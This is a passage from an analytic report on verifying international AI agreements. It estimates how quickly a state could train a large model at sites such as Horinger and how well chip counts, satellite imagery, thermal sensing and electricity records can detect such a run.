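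The calculation also assumes that all the chips at a site work as one machine. Epoch AI groups buildings less than about 10 kilometres apart into a single data centre, whether or not a network connects them. If no network connects the buildings at Horinger, the largest of the three operating buildings, which has about 40,000 H100-equivalents, would need 37 days to perform 10^26 operations.

A government can also use an estimate of the chip stock to work out how quickly it must detect a change of use. Suppose it wants to know of a switch to training before the run is a tenth complete. For a run of 10^26 operations at Horinger, it has 1.8 days to get from the first sign to a confirmed finding. At a site the size of Colossus II, it has about three hours, or 31 hours if the run is 10^27 operations. A satellite that passes every few days could be fast enough for a long run at a small site, but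 would be too slow for a short run at a large one.

The same arithmetic applies to what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, in which a data centre's operator registers its chips' work to show that the unregistered chip-hours are too few for a violation. At 40% of peak performance, 10^26 operations take about 35 million H100-equivalent hours, and Horinger supplies about 710 million a year. To rule out one such run, the operator would have to account for more than 95% of the year's hours, or more than 99.6% at a site 14 times larger.

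### Correcting an old count

An old count is too low if the stock has grown since. When the stock doubles at a steady pace, the size of the error is

factor = 2^(lag / doubling time)

*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) gives Epoch AI's current estimate of the doubling time. Quarterly sales of computing power grew faster in 2023, at roughly sixfold a year, according to Epoch AI.

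Nine months is the doubling time of new capacity, but breakout time depends on total capacity. After a slowdown, the total keeps growing faster than sales for a while, because its growth rate is sales divided by stock, and that ratio falls only gradually. Epoch AI's other figures fit this pattern. The total grew about 3.3-fold a year on average from 2022 to Epoch AI's January 2026 count, or a doubling every seven months. Epoch AI estimates that it tripled in 2025. The newest figure, from *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026), is 2.6-fold growth in compute capacity over a year, or a doubling about every 8.7 months. Nine months is therefore a reasonable value for the total too, and seven is a cautious one.

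| Age of the count | Error if the stock doubles every 9 months | Error if it doubles every 7 months | Corrected time for 10^26 operations, old count 81,000 (9 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.08 | 1.10 | 16.7 days |
| 3 months | 1.26 | 1.35 | 14.3 days |
| 6 months | 1.59 | 1.81 | 11.4 days |
| 12 months | 2.52 | 3.28 | 7.2 days |

A three-month-old count therefore overstates the breakout time by about four days in 18. That error is tolerable for a government that wants to know whether a rival needs weeks or months.

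The correction suits a whole country's fleet better than a single site, which grows in jumps as buildings open. Epoch AI's estimate for Horinger stayed at 19,000 H100-equivalents from June 2025 to 5 March 2026, while the formula would have nearly doubled it. When Building 5 opened, the estimate almost doubled within 98 days, while the formula would have added only 28%. Buildings under construction are a better guide than the formula to one site's next few months. World supply also grows unevenly. Shipments of the TPU chips that Broadcom makes for Google doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

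### The larger error in the count itself

Cottier and Bye's 90% interval for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. 10^26 operations would take 41 days at the low end and ten at the high end. A count's age would cause an error as large as the gap between 81,000 and 141,000 only after more than seven months, and an error as large as the full interval only after about 18 months.

Part of the uncertainty comes from the site's power, which Epoch AI estimates to within a factor of 1.4 about 80% of the time. Most of the rest comes from not knowing which chips are inside. Cottier and Bye infer the mix from Huawei's sales, assuming chips go into service four months after sale.

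The age of a chip count matters more where sales records are good. For Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips in the first quarter of 2024, Epoch AI's 90% interval reaches 15% below the central estimate and 18% above it. If the number of chips doubles every nine months, growth exceeds that margin in little more than two months. For Huawei's Ascend 910C in the same quarter, the interval runs from half the central estimate to double it, and Epoch AI warns against taking even that range too literally. Growth would take nine months to produce an error that large. A government watching Nvidia chips should therefore seek fresher data, while one watching Huawei chips would benefit more from a better count, even a late one.

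While the stock is growing, an old count is always too low, and the formula removes most of that error. The interval extends both above and below the estimate, and no formula narrows it. An analyst who wants a safe lower limit on breakout time should therefore start from the top of the interval and then correct for age. For Horinger, with data three months old, this gives 141,000 × 1.26, or about 178,000 H100-equivalents, and a breakout time of eight days for 10^26 operations, compared with 18 days from the central estimate.

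### Better algorithms

A chip count limits how many operations a rival can do. What other states fear is a level of capability, and better algorithms reduce the operations needed to reach it. If the requirement halves every h months, an old estimate of breakout time is too long by

2^(lag × (1/doubling time + 1/h))

Suppose h is nine months, the same as the doubling time of the stock. A year later, a capability that had taken 10^26 operations would take 4 × 10^25, and Horinger could reach it in seven days without adding a chip. If the stock had also grown at the world rate that year, it would take under three days. AI may be shortening h. The acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic could mean that software now advances about three times as fast as before, which would cut an h of nine months to three, so the requirement would halve during a single three-month dash.

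An analyst can correct for growth in the number of chips, because manufacturers and customs offices keep records. There is no comparable record of better training methods that a rival has kept secret. Published research gives a minimum for how far the computation needed to reach a given capability has fallen, and a rival may be well ahead of it. If a state keeps its alarm fixed at 10^26 operations, a rival will eventually be able to reach the same capability without triggering it.

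Scher gives a reason to think compute still slows this kind of progress. Practitioners report that many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, and some of the most important innovations bring a different benefit in a large run than in a small one. Testing ideas takes more chips than inventing them, and larger clusters are easier to detect. But Scher also notes that nobody has publicly established how far compute limits frontier research. Breakout estimates therefore become less reliable over time, at a rate outsiders can't measure.

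### Small sites, rented chips and small runs

A count of known sites can miss a large part of a country's AI compute. Epoch AI estimated on 3 December 2026 that its data-centre database covered 46% of the world's deployed AI compute, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Adding up the listed sites would therefore understate the world total by a factor of about 2.2, which is as large an error as using a count that is ten months old. Most of the listed sites are in the United States, so the database may cover a smaller share of a rival's compute elsewhere. Sites under 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of compute.

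Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres, since many sites may be able to share one run. A national chip total gives a much shorter breakout time than any single site in the country. Cottier and Bye cite 907,000 Ascend 910C and 600,000 Ascend 910B chips that Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026. At Epoch AI's conversion rates, these come to about 900,000 H100-equivalents, or eleven times the capacity at Horinger. If all of them could work on one run at 40% of peak, 10^27 operations would take 16 days, compared with 180 at Horinger alone. Slow links between sites would lower the share of peak, and at 20% the run would take 32 days.

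Even a national total leaves out the chips a rival uses in other countries. About 72% of the world's AI compute has landed in the United States since 2022 and about 10% in China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, published in January 2026, puts the world's stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. If 72% of that was in the United States, a rival that rented 1% of the US stock would have about 108,000 H100-equivalents, more than Horinger holds. Chinese companies may have a reason to use chips abroad. In the newsletter *AI*, Parekh quotes a press report in which an unnamed source said Beijing had told them to keep their use of Nvidia chips overseas. This is weak evidence of such a policy, and it doesn't show that a dash is under way.

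It is hard to tell who is using rented chips, even when analysts know the building well, because the contracts are often secret. But if the chips are on a watching government's own territory or an ally's, that government can require the company renting them out to name the customer, which it can't do at Horinger.

Finally, some dangerous work needs too few operations for a chip count to rule it out. A stage of post-training that took 10^24 operations would occupy Horinger for just over four hours, and a site a hundredth of its size for 18 days. Barnett and Scher point out that outsiders probably have good visibility into AI projects as long as frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, and that this could change. Scher adds that AI systems may come to do most AI research. They are easy to copy, and the smaller ones can run on consumer hardware that a count of data-centre chips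 would miss.

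## Satellite images of data centres

Most public estimates of how many chips a rival has at a site start from satellite photographs. At Horinger, analysts counted the cooling equipment on each building, worked out how much power the machines inside could use, and then estimated the number of chips. The method works best during construction, because building a site takes months and covers a lot of ground. Whether it is fast enough for other uses depends on the time between ordering an image and getting an analyst's finding.

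### From order to finding

The first delay is the wait for a satellite to pass overhead. Sentinel-2, the European Union's free imaging programme, has three identical satellites in orbit, launched in 2015, 2017 and 2024, according to eoPortal, a catalogue of satellite missions. Each repeats its path every 10 days, so two of them together pass over a place on the equator every five days. The wait is shorter at higher latitudes, where the strips they photograph overlap more. It is two to three days at mid-latitudes, where Horinger lies, according to rasdaman, a service that supplies the data.

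The European Commission (2025) kept the oldest of the three satellites, Sentinel-2A, in service because users asked for it. It photographs Europe every 10 days and the whole globe every 20 days, which cuts the average interval between passes at the equator from five days to four. The arrangement runs until 31 December 2026, according to the European Space Agency's notice *Sentinel-2A Extension Campaign*.

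A Sentinel-2 pixel covers 10 metres on the ground, which is enough to show cleared land or a new hall. Planet Labs, an American company, photographs most of the world's land about once a day at roughly three metres per pixel. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires pixels of 30 centimetres or less, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Satellites that sharp cover only a narrow strip, so a customer has to ask the operator to point one at the site. Epoch AI does this through an online platform that sells images from operators such as Vantor and Airbus.

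An order for a satellite image joins a queue with other customers' orders. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite passes frequent enough that a customer could always buy an image, except over very cloudy or rainy regions. But a recent sharp image costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars, and money limits how many images small organisations can get more than orbits do. Epoch AI's log for Horinger has entries three days apart in June 2025 and then none for 267 days. Epoch AI lists five sharp images of Google's data centre in Omaha, where builders started clearing land in November 2021.

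Cloud and darkness spoil some passes. If each pass has an independent 50% chance of being clear, a satellite system that returns every five days has a 75% chance of getting at least one clear image in 10 days. One that returns every two and a half days has a 94% chance. The Netherlands Space Office made the same point when it welcomed the third Sentinel-2 satellite, which helps most in places where it often rains. Optical satellites also need sunlight, and Sentinel-2 crosses each place at about the same time every morning, so an analyst who relied on it would never see a night-time delivery.

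Radar satellites send out their own microwaves and record the echo, so they work at night and through cloud. The European programme's radar satellites, Sentinel-1C and 1D, have a nominal revisit interval of six days, according to ESA's *Sentinel-1 orbital reconfiguration dates*. eoPortal gives their finest resolution as 5 metres and their widest strip as 400 kilometres, but no single mode offers both. An analyst could use radar to follow the construction of a steel frame through a month of cloud. But radar images have no colour and do not show thin vapour, so they lack the two signs that analysts used at Horinger to tell that a building was running. The Federation lists radar among the sensors that researchers still have to assess for tracking data centres.

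After recording a strip of ground, the satellite has to send the image to a ground station. ESA's *System Technical Budget* explains that a Sentinel may send one continuous recording in several portions, so the part that shows a particular site may arrive later than the rest. The operator then processes and delivers the image, and an analyst has to find time to study it.

Horinger is an example of how long the last steps can take in public research. Vantor's satellite photographed the site on 18 August 2026, and Cottier and Bye published their study 86 days later, on 12 November. Building 5 had started up some time after the previous image on 12 May, so the study was published between 86 and 184 days after the start-up, or 135 days on average. The average would have been about 89 days with images every five days and the same lag before publication, or 56 days with the same sparse images and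 a finding within a week. Epoch AI may have reached its conclusion well before it published, and an intelligence service doesn't have to write a public report, so 86 days is closer to an upper limit than to a typical figure.

Software can speed up the analysis of images. Vantor (2026) advertises a service that repeatedly images data centres and automatically detects objects and changes, such as new activity near a site or altered access routes. The company's description is evidence that the service exists, but not of how often it misses changes or raises false alarms. A shortage of chips is unlikely to prevent the development of such software. Shilov (2026) reports that Chang Guang Satellite Technology, which operates China's Jilin-1 fleet of commercial imaging satellites, needed only 16 Nvidia A800 chips to train software that recognises military targets. Data centres are harder to recognise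 in one respect, because their buildings closely resemble warehouses and factories.

An automatic system that dates changes accurately may still be too slow to give warning. CESBIO's *Three Sentinel-2 satellites instead of two* describes software that finds the day snow disappears from each patch of ground by interpolating between a whole year of images. More satellite passes make the date more accurate, but the software also uses images taken after the snow has melted. An analyst watching for a rival's dash to build data centres has only the images taken so far.

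States with their own spy satellites can probably do all of this faster, but they keep their satellites' resolution, revisit interval and backlog secret. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of how to enforce AI agreements, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) write that the smallest site these states could find is hard to estimate from public information. The published figures therefore probably understate what a wealthy government can do.

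### What an analyst can read from above

Construction follows a fairly fixed order. Builders clear the site, lay foundations, put up a steel frame, add the roof and walls, and then install cooling equipment and substations before the building goes into service. The Federation proposes using these stages as a checklist to estimate how far along a project is. A separate sharp image of the foundations is worth taking before the roof covers them, because they may show how many rows of equipment the hall will hold.

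These stages give long warning. Builders at Horinger were already working on Building 6 in August 2026, and Epoch AI expects it to start operating in February 2028. That date averages two estimates, one based on earlier Horinger buildings, which took about two years from the start of the shell, and one based on a similar Huawei building at Wuhu, which took about 550 days. The largest American sites can go faster. Epoch AI's first survey, *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), found that they take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt. Even in the fastest case, five looks at five-day intervals would take only 25 of the 365 days, and a backlog of two more weeks would do little harm.

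Finished data centres are harder to recognise. A data hall is usually the largest building in its area, with a flat, pale roof, and so is a warehouse. Epoch AI relies on three features in combination:

- **Cooling equipment** appears as rectangular units with fans on top, on the roof or beside the building.
- **Backup generators** stand in a row along the wall. They are long, narrow boxes, sometimes with exhaust stacks, and have no fans.
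- **Substations** in the United States look like grey slabs covered with boxes and cables. In China, builders often put them inside a rectangular building with cables coming out of it.

If a large building has only lorries and loading bays around its edges, it is probably a warehouse.

The size of a substation can also give a rough idea of a site's power. At the first Colossus site in Memphis, the local utility had published the capacity of one large substation as 150 megawatts. An image from October 2025 showed a third substation of about the same size, so the Federation's analyst inferred that it could also supply about 150 megawatts. That agreed with the utility's plan to deliver another 150 megawatts that autumn. The larger of the two earlier substations was supplying 142 megawatts. The inference relied on the utility's published figure for a nearby substation of similar size, and a watching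 state may not have such a figure for a site in a closed country.

### Estimating power from cooling equipment

Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the equipment that removes the heat indicates how much power the chips can draw. Epoch AI studied the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that an analyst can predict a unit's capacity from its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it covers. The estimate for a whole building is then

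IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power that computing equipment uses. The cooling overhead is a little more than one because power supplies and lights also give off heat. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a building's total power to its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for others unless it has better evidence.

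One building at Google's Omaha site has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives their combined cooling capacity as 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the site lists a cooling water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts. Cooling capacity lies between IT power and total facility power, which is at most 1.2 times IT power. The chips and their servers can therefore draw between about 175 and 210 megawatts.

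According to the manufacturers' specifications, a cooling unit's true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch AI has found smaller errors in practice. The estimates were nearly perfect in the two cases where it knew the true cooling capacity, and between 77% and 118% of the reference value where it had only some other figure for comparison. But Epoch AI had adjusted the model using those same reference values, after larger errors early on, so the comparison probably understates the model's error. Epoch AI's broader margin of a factor of 1.4 is the safer guide.

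The worst errors come from mistaking one kind of equipment for another. Epoch AI's cooling-tower formula gave 1.5 gigawatts for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for a building of that size, because the equipment was actually air-cooled condensers. Epoch AI's model doesn't cover standard Amazon buildings, which can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips with no obvious fans outside. A second source helps in such cases. For OpenAI's Abilene site in Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of the power per building, from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147.

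Cooling equipment shows how much computing a building can support, but the operator may not have filled it. At Horinger, the model gives 286 megawatts of IT power for the four buildings with dense cooling. Epoch AI then multiplies this by about 0.76, the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger district, to get just under 220 megawatts. The estimate relies on that reported share because satellite images can't show the racks inside the buildings.

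### Checking a company's claims at Ajman

The Federation tested how well satellite images could check a company's announcements about a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The builder, Khazna Data Centers, planned 20 halls of 5 megawatts each. The Federation's analyst compared free images taken between May 2024 and November 2025 with Khazna's announcements.

| Date | Khazna's announcement | What the images show |
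|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | None yet | 3 May: two fenced construction yards and some temporary storage units |
| October 2024 | 15 October: work has started, and the site will be operational by the third quarter of 2025 | 14 October: the outline of the site and a dark line of disturbed ground |
| April 2025 | 21 April: the steel structures are complete, and the first phase is due in December 2026 | 3 April: foundations not yet fully laid |
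| August 2025 | | 22 August: steel nearing completion, with bare foundation at the eastern end |
| November 2025 | | 13 November: roof well advanced |

The first announcement was accurate, as a low-resolution Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows the ground already broken. The claim about the steel was wrong by about four months, unless Khazna meant something else by "steel structures", which the Federation's analyst considers possible. The original opening date was also implausible, because most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to operation. By April 2025 Khazna was giving a date that fitted the images much better.

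The images of 3 April were already 18 days old when Khazna made the steel claim, so an analyst could have used them to refute it the same day. A government that kept a file of recent images for each site could check a company's statements almost at once. The May 2024 image shows work at the site more than five months before Khazna announced anything, but two fenced yards could have been the start of almost any building, and there was a housing development to the east. Without the announcement, an analyst would have had no reason to connect the construction with AI.

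### Signs of operation at Horinger

Horinger is a harder case because Huawei does not publish whether each building is running. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Cottier and Bye used the number of cooling towers to distinguish AI buildings from ordinary ones. They excluded the North zone because its buildings have far fewer towers, and in one case none that they could see. Modern AI servers draw more than ten times as much power per rack as the industry average, so buildings with so little cooling are unlikely to hold many of them.

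The analysts looked for two signs to decide which of the other buildings were running. The first was condensed water vapour above a cooling tower, which appears when the tower is giving off heat. Vapour shows up best in cold or damp air, so its absence on a warm, dry day means little. Its absence above Building 4 on 5 March 2026 was stronger evidence that the building was not running, because vapour was visible above Building 1 in the same weather.

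The second sign was coloured smears on the cooling fans, which showed that the fans were spinning. An imaging satellite records different colours at slightly different moments, so a moving blade appears in a different place in each colour. The smears in the image of 18 August 2026, together with the building's finished appearance, were the evidence that Building 5 had opened.

A turning fan shows that the building is giving off heat, but not how many chips are running or what they are being used for. If the use of the Horinger site changed completely, the roofs would probably look the same.

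### Construction and operation

The Federation concludes that optical images are better for monitoring construction than continuing operations. Archived images are easier to get than new ones, and a finished data centre changes little on the outside. Cars in the car park show only that staff are probably there. At Horinger, analysts did establish from above that buildings had come into operation, but that happens once, at the end of construction. Later changes leave little to compare from one image to the next. Other satellites detect heat or exhaust gases. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) uses satellite measurements of exhaust gases from the gas turbines at Colossus 2.

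Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the AI data centre industry, were more sceptical. According to the Federation, they argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power, because an analyst can hardly determine the number of chips, their type or the power they consume. The Federation accepts that images cannot show the chips, but replies that analysts can use them to check visible construction independently and to support broad estimates of capacity.

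Later work has partly settled the dispute. Heim and Pilz were too pessimistic about power, since the cooling model usually gives a fair estimate of a site's capacity. The Federation's analyst noted that Epoch AI's estimates for the first Colossus site ranged from 200 to 500 megawatts against a published expectation of 300, which is wide but still useful. A site's capacity does not show how much power it uses, however, and their objection about chips still holds, as the nearly fourfold range in the estimate for Horinger shows. A state can rely on satellite images to tell whether a rival is adding a large building, but it needs other sources to learn the kind and number of chips inside.

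### Finding sites that nobody has listed

All the cases so far involve sites whose locations were already known. For these, an analyst can order a high-resolution image of a few square kilometres and compare it with the previous one. Finding a new site takes longer because the analyst must first decide which of millions of buildings to look at.

China covers about 9.6 million square kilometres. At the lowest price the Federation quotes, $15 a square kilometre, one sweep of sharp images of the whole country would cost about $144 million. An analyst spending ten seconds on each square kilometre would need nearly 27,000 hours, or about 13 years of full-time work. A state could speed this up by hiring more people, using software, skipping deserts and searching along power lines, because a large data centre needs a substation. But if it completed one sweep a year, a new site would first be imaged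 after six months on average, compared with days for a site on the list.

Searchers begin with coarse, free images. When Epoch AI read that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, its analysts scanned the county in Google Earth and Sentinel-2 for freshly cleared land. They zoomed in on one large patch, saw buildings that could be data centres, and matched them with a known Amazon site in Indiana. Software can do part of the search for cleared land. *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers* (Janosov, 2026) measures clearing around known data centres, using Sentinel-2 images taken at matching times of year so that seasonal changes are not mistaken for clearing. Used for a national search, this method would also pick up new housing estates and quarries, and it would miss a data centre inside an existing factory.

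Epoch AI's list shows how quickly a small team can work through such a search. In November 2025 it covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI compute. Thirteen months later it covered 46%. Epoch AI mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024 and gives priority to large ones, so some of the missing compute was left out by choice rather than hidden. In China, Cottier and Bye report searching the main data-centre hubs broadly and reviewing several leading candidates in detail. Only two other sites seemed likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. A state planning a secret project could build outside those hubs.

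The smallest site that a search can find depends on the cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten trace how the visible signs fade as a site shrinks:

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment outside | Why it stands out or doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Tall cooling towers on the ground, or a large chiller plant | Unusual beside a building of about 2,000 square metres |
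| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers in long boxes | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have the same ones |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A few small outdoor units; the whole site fits in a 12-metre container | 43% of American commercial buildings have similar units |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can still find most sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that detection becomes much harder below that. Their main evidence is a classifier that Joshua Clymer built to recognise data centres. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. The two authors acknowledge that their threshold rests on this single analysis.

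The Federation is less confident that analysts can find even the largest data centres from scratch, because the buildings may look too generic, and it regards automatic detection as mostly an idea so far. The two views are partly about different tasks. A classifier that recognises data centres in a sample of sites has not yet been used to search a whole country, where ordinary buildings vastly outnumber data centres. About 3% of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, or 30,000 in every million, and an analyst would need sharp images to tell a small rooftop unit from a tall array on the ground. Amazon's buildings without visible fans are a problem for both views, since they can be far above 10 megawatts.

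A site just below the threshold, with 10,000 H100-equivalents running at 40% of peak performance, would need about 146 days for a run of 10^26 operations, which is too slow for a dash. Ten such sites working together perfectly would need about 15 days. Sites with less efficient chips are somewhat easier to find because they use more power for the same computing capacity. A 10-megawatt site filled with the same chips as Horinger would hold fewer than 5,000 H100-equivalents.

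Sales records give a rough upper limit on how many AI chips a search could miss. Of 20.2 million AI chips produced worldwide, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. The largest possible hidden cluster would therefore have about a million chips. This limit is weak for China, where 1.12 million of the untraced chips are located. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state conceals its sites, nobody can fully rule out hidden ones with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

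## Heat and electricity use observed from outside

A finished data centre looks much the same in ordinary photographs, but its heat output and electricity use change with the computing work inside. Any state with access to an infrared satellite can look for the heat. Electricity use is harder to follow from abroad because utilities and grid operators hold most of the useful records, but if a site burns fuel to generate its own power, outsiders can measure its exhaust.

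### Turning heat into a temperature reading

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, because moving charge through resistance warms the silicon and the chip does no lasting work on anything else. The light that carries its results out through fibre-optic cables holds a negligible share of the energy. Electrical losses on the way to the chip also become heat. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts them at 2–3% in the site's wiring, 2–4% in the battery-backed supply that bridges power cuts, 4–6% in the racks' power supplies and 8–12% in the regulators next to the chips. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), one H100 draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home. The rest of the server brings that to around a kilowatt, all of which the site must remove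 as heat.

Every surface gives off infrared radiation, and the amount rises steeply with temperature:

radiated power per square metre = ε σ T⁴

A surface radiates εσT⁴ watts per square metre, where T is its temperature in kelvin, σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ and ε, the emissivity, is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the material. With ε at 1, a roof at 27°C radiates 459 watts per square metre and one at 37°C radiates 524, or 14% more. A thermal satellite measures this radiation at wavelengths that pass through clear air. Software then corrects for the atmosphere and converts the reading into a surface temperature, as *Wildfire Propagation Modeling using Satellite-Derived Parameters and Generalized Elliptical Frames* (2025) explains.

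A thermal satellite image shows the temperature of surfaces, which can differ a good deal from that of the air, as *Satellite-derived Land Surface Temperatures Strongly Mischaracterise Urban Heat Hazard* (2025) stresses. The sensor picks up the metal housing of a cooling unit and largely misses the hot air it blows out. Bare metal also has a low emissivity, so it looks colder than concrete at the same temperature. *HeatMat* (2026), a simulation of heat in cities, reproduced the pattern in a satellite image of Detroit but not the absolute temperatures, and attributed the gap partly to missing corrections for air and emissivity. Comparing a cooling unit with an identical one beside it, or with itself on another date, is more reliable than relying on its absolute temperature.

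Suppose a cooling unit covers 10 by 10 metres and runs 20 degrees hotter than the roof around it. In an image with 100-metre pixels, it fills 1% of a pixel and raises that pixel's average temperature by 0.2 degrees, which a passing cloud shadow could hide. In an image with 3.5-metre pixels, it fills about eight pixels. Coarse images can still show that a large campus has warmed up, because ten such units in one 100-metre pixel would raise its average by two degrees.

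Sunshine heats roofs and car parks, so idle equipment may look warm at midday. Night images avoid most of this problem, although roads and concrete stay warm for hours after sunset. Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for buildings whose temperature stays within a narrow range day and night because the chips and their cooling run constantly. An analyst would need at least two images of a site, one from the afternoon and one from before dawn.

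Thick cloud blocks the method altogether. Its droplets absorb the radiation from the ground and emit their own, so the satellite measures the temperature of the cloud top, according to *Fast Fourier Convolutional GAN for 30 m Clear-Sky Land Surface Temperature* (2026). Thin cloud is more likely to mislead because it lets part of the signal through and makes the ground look slightly colder than it is.

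Evaporative cooling weakens the thermal signal even in clear weather. A cooling tower removes heat by evaporating water, which absorbs about 2.4 megajoules per kilogram. A 10-megawatt site that relied on evaporation would vaporise about four kilograms of water every second, and the vapour would carry off the heat at little more than air temperature. Horinger uses cooling towers, so it probably looks much cooler from orbit than a site of the same power with dry, air-cooled chillers. A thermal image is therefore better evidence that a building is running than of how many megawatts it uses.

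### Free and commercial thermal satellites

The free systems offer either frequent images or moderately sharp ones. VIIRS, an instrument on American weather satellites, covers every place at least twice a day, but its finest pixels are 375 metres wide. Landsat, an American land-imaging programme, has 100-metre thermal pixels, and each satellite passes over the same place every 16 days.

The British company SatVu sells much sharper images. Its HotSat-2 satellite, launched on 30 March 2026, has 3.5-metre pixels. SatNow's *SatVu Begins Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Imaging Satellite* reports that customers can now order images routinely. Each image covers 16 square kilometres, which is enough for a known campus, but covering all of China would take about 600,000 images. In September, an American competitor, Hydrosat (2026), announced Osiris, a group of satellites with daily coverage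 over wide areas.

| System | Pixel width | Time between looks | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIIRS (free) | 375 metres at best | Half a day | In service |
| Landsat (free) | 100 metres | 16 days for each satellite | In service |
| HotSat-2 (SatVu) | 3.5 metres | Depends on orders to one satellite | In service |
| Larger HotSat fleet (SatVu) | 3.5 metres | "Up to 20" looks a day, by the company's account | Planned |
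| Osiris (Hydrosat) | "High-resolution" | One day | Planned |

If half of all looks succeed, one Landsat satellite would take 24 days on average to detect a campus warming up, plus the time for analysis. A system that looks once a day would take 1.5 days. Looking 20 times a day instead of once would speed up detection by less than a factor of 20, because a full day of solid cloud would block all 20 looks.

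The figure of 20 looks a day comes from SatVu, as reported in *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026). The company plans eight or more satellites, and the next is due in late 2026, according to Space and Defense's *SatVu hires two executives after HotSat-2 launch*. With eight, each satellite would have to provide an average of 2.5 looks a day. That is possible only if the satellites can photograph sites far to the side of their paths, where each pixel covers more ground. A government planning its monitoring today should count on one HotSat satellite and any satellites of its own.

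### What the Rockdale image shows

On 16 December 2025, SatVu (2025) published a thermal image, at 3.5-metre resolution, of a large bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. Bitcoin mines are buildings full of chips that run calculations to earn cryptocurrency, and they need power and cooling on the same scale as AI data centres. The image shows warm patches over some rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards, while other equipment of the same kind is cool. SatVu interprets the warm units as active and the cool ones as idle.

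That interpretation is sound for comparing equipment within one image, because all of it was under the same sky at the same moment. The comparison doesn't need exact temperatures, which are the weakest part of thermal measurement. But SatVu published no operating records from the mine for counting errors, and an idle chiller beside a busy one may only be a spare. The image shows which cooling and electrical equipment was hot, but estimating the mine's power use would need more evidence.

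SatVu also described the image as revealing activity in "near-real-time". According to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, a Space.com article, the image most likely dates from 2023, because the company's first satellite failed that December and the second had not yet flown. If so, it was published at least two years after it was taken. The delay had commercial and technical causes and does not show how fast SatVu can deliver now, but the image cannot support a claim about speed.

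Better evidence on speed comes from a Cuban oil refinery. SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) reports that HotSat-2 recorded heat at the refinery on 25 April 2026, two days before the government announced its first products from domestic crude. SatVu released the image on 7 May, ten days after the announcement, though a paying customer may have had it sooner. The release also reports that a gas plant in Australia was running at 50% of capacity, but doesn't explain how SatVu calculated that figure or how far off it could be.

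SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) tells investors that the start of operations at a data centre is "often visible days or weeks before public announcements". That is plausible, because companies choose when to announce openings. The article also says the service works "regardless of weather", but infrared cameras cannot see through thick cloud.

### Electricity records and their delays

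Utilities have the most direct record of a site's electricity use, often hour by hour. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the pattern to look for is a high, continuous load that hardly varies between day and night, unlike that of most offices and shops. A foreign government would need the utility's cooperation or a source inside it to search for this pattern, and many other customers would match it too. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, probably an undercount, and 137 American cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10,275 megawatts. Smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants also run around the clock.

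Utilities sometimes publish information about a site's power supply. On 9 July 2024, the Memphis utility published the planned capacity of the large substation at the first Colossus site, according to the Federation of American Scientists. This was 34 days after xAI announced the project and well before a satellite could have photographed the finished substation. The utility did not disclose how much power xAI was receiving until May 2025.

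The lags differ sharply between the two countries most concerned:

| Record | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Demand across a whole grid region | Hourly figures, public within about a day | Mainly monthly totals by broad sector, two to three weeks after the month ends |
| One customer's electricity use | The utility knows at once and seldom publishes | State-owned grid companies know at once and do not routinely publish |
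| Grid disturbances | Operators see them in seconds; public accounts take weeks to years | Outsiders depend on what the operators choose to release |
| Gas deliveries by pipeline | Daily postings for many points on interstate lines | Mainly national totals, monthly |
| Turbine exhaust measured from orbit | Hourly images, which analysts average over two weeks | Hourly images from a South Korean satellite instrument, and daily ones from others |

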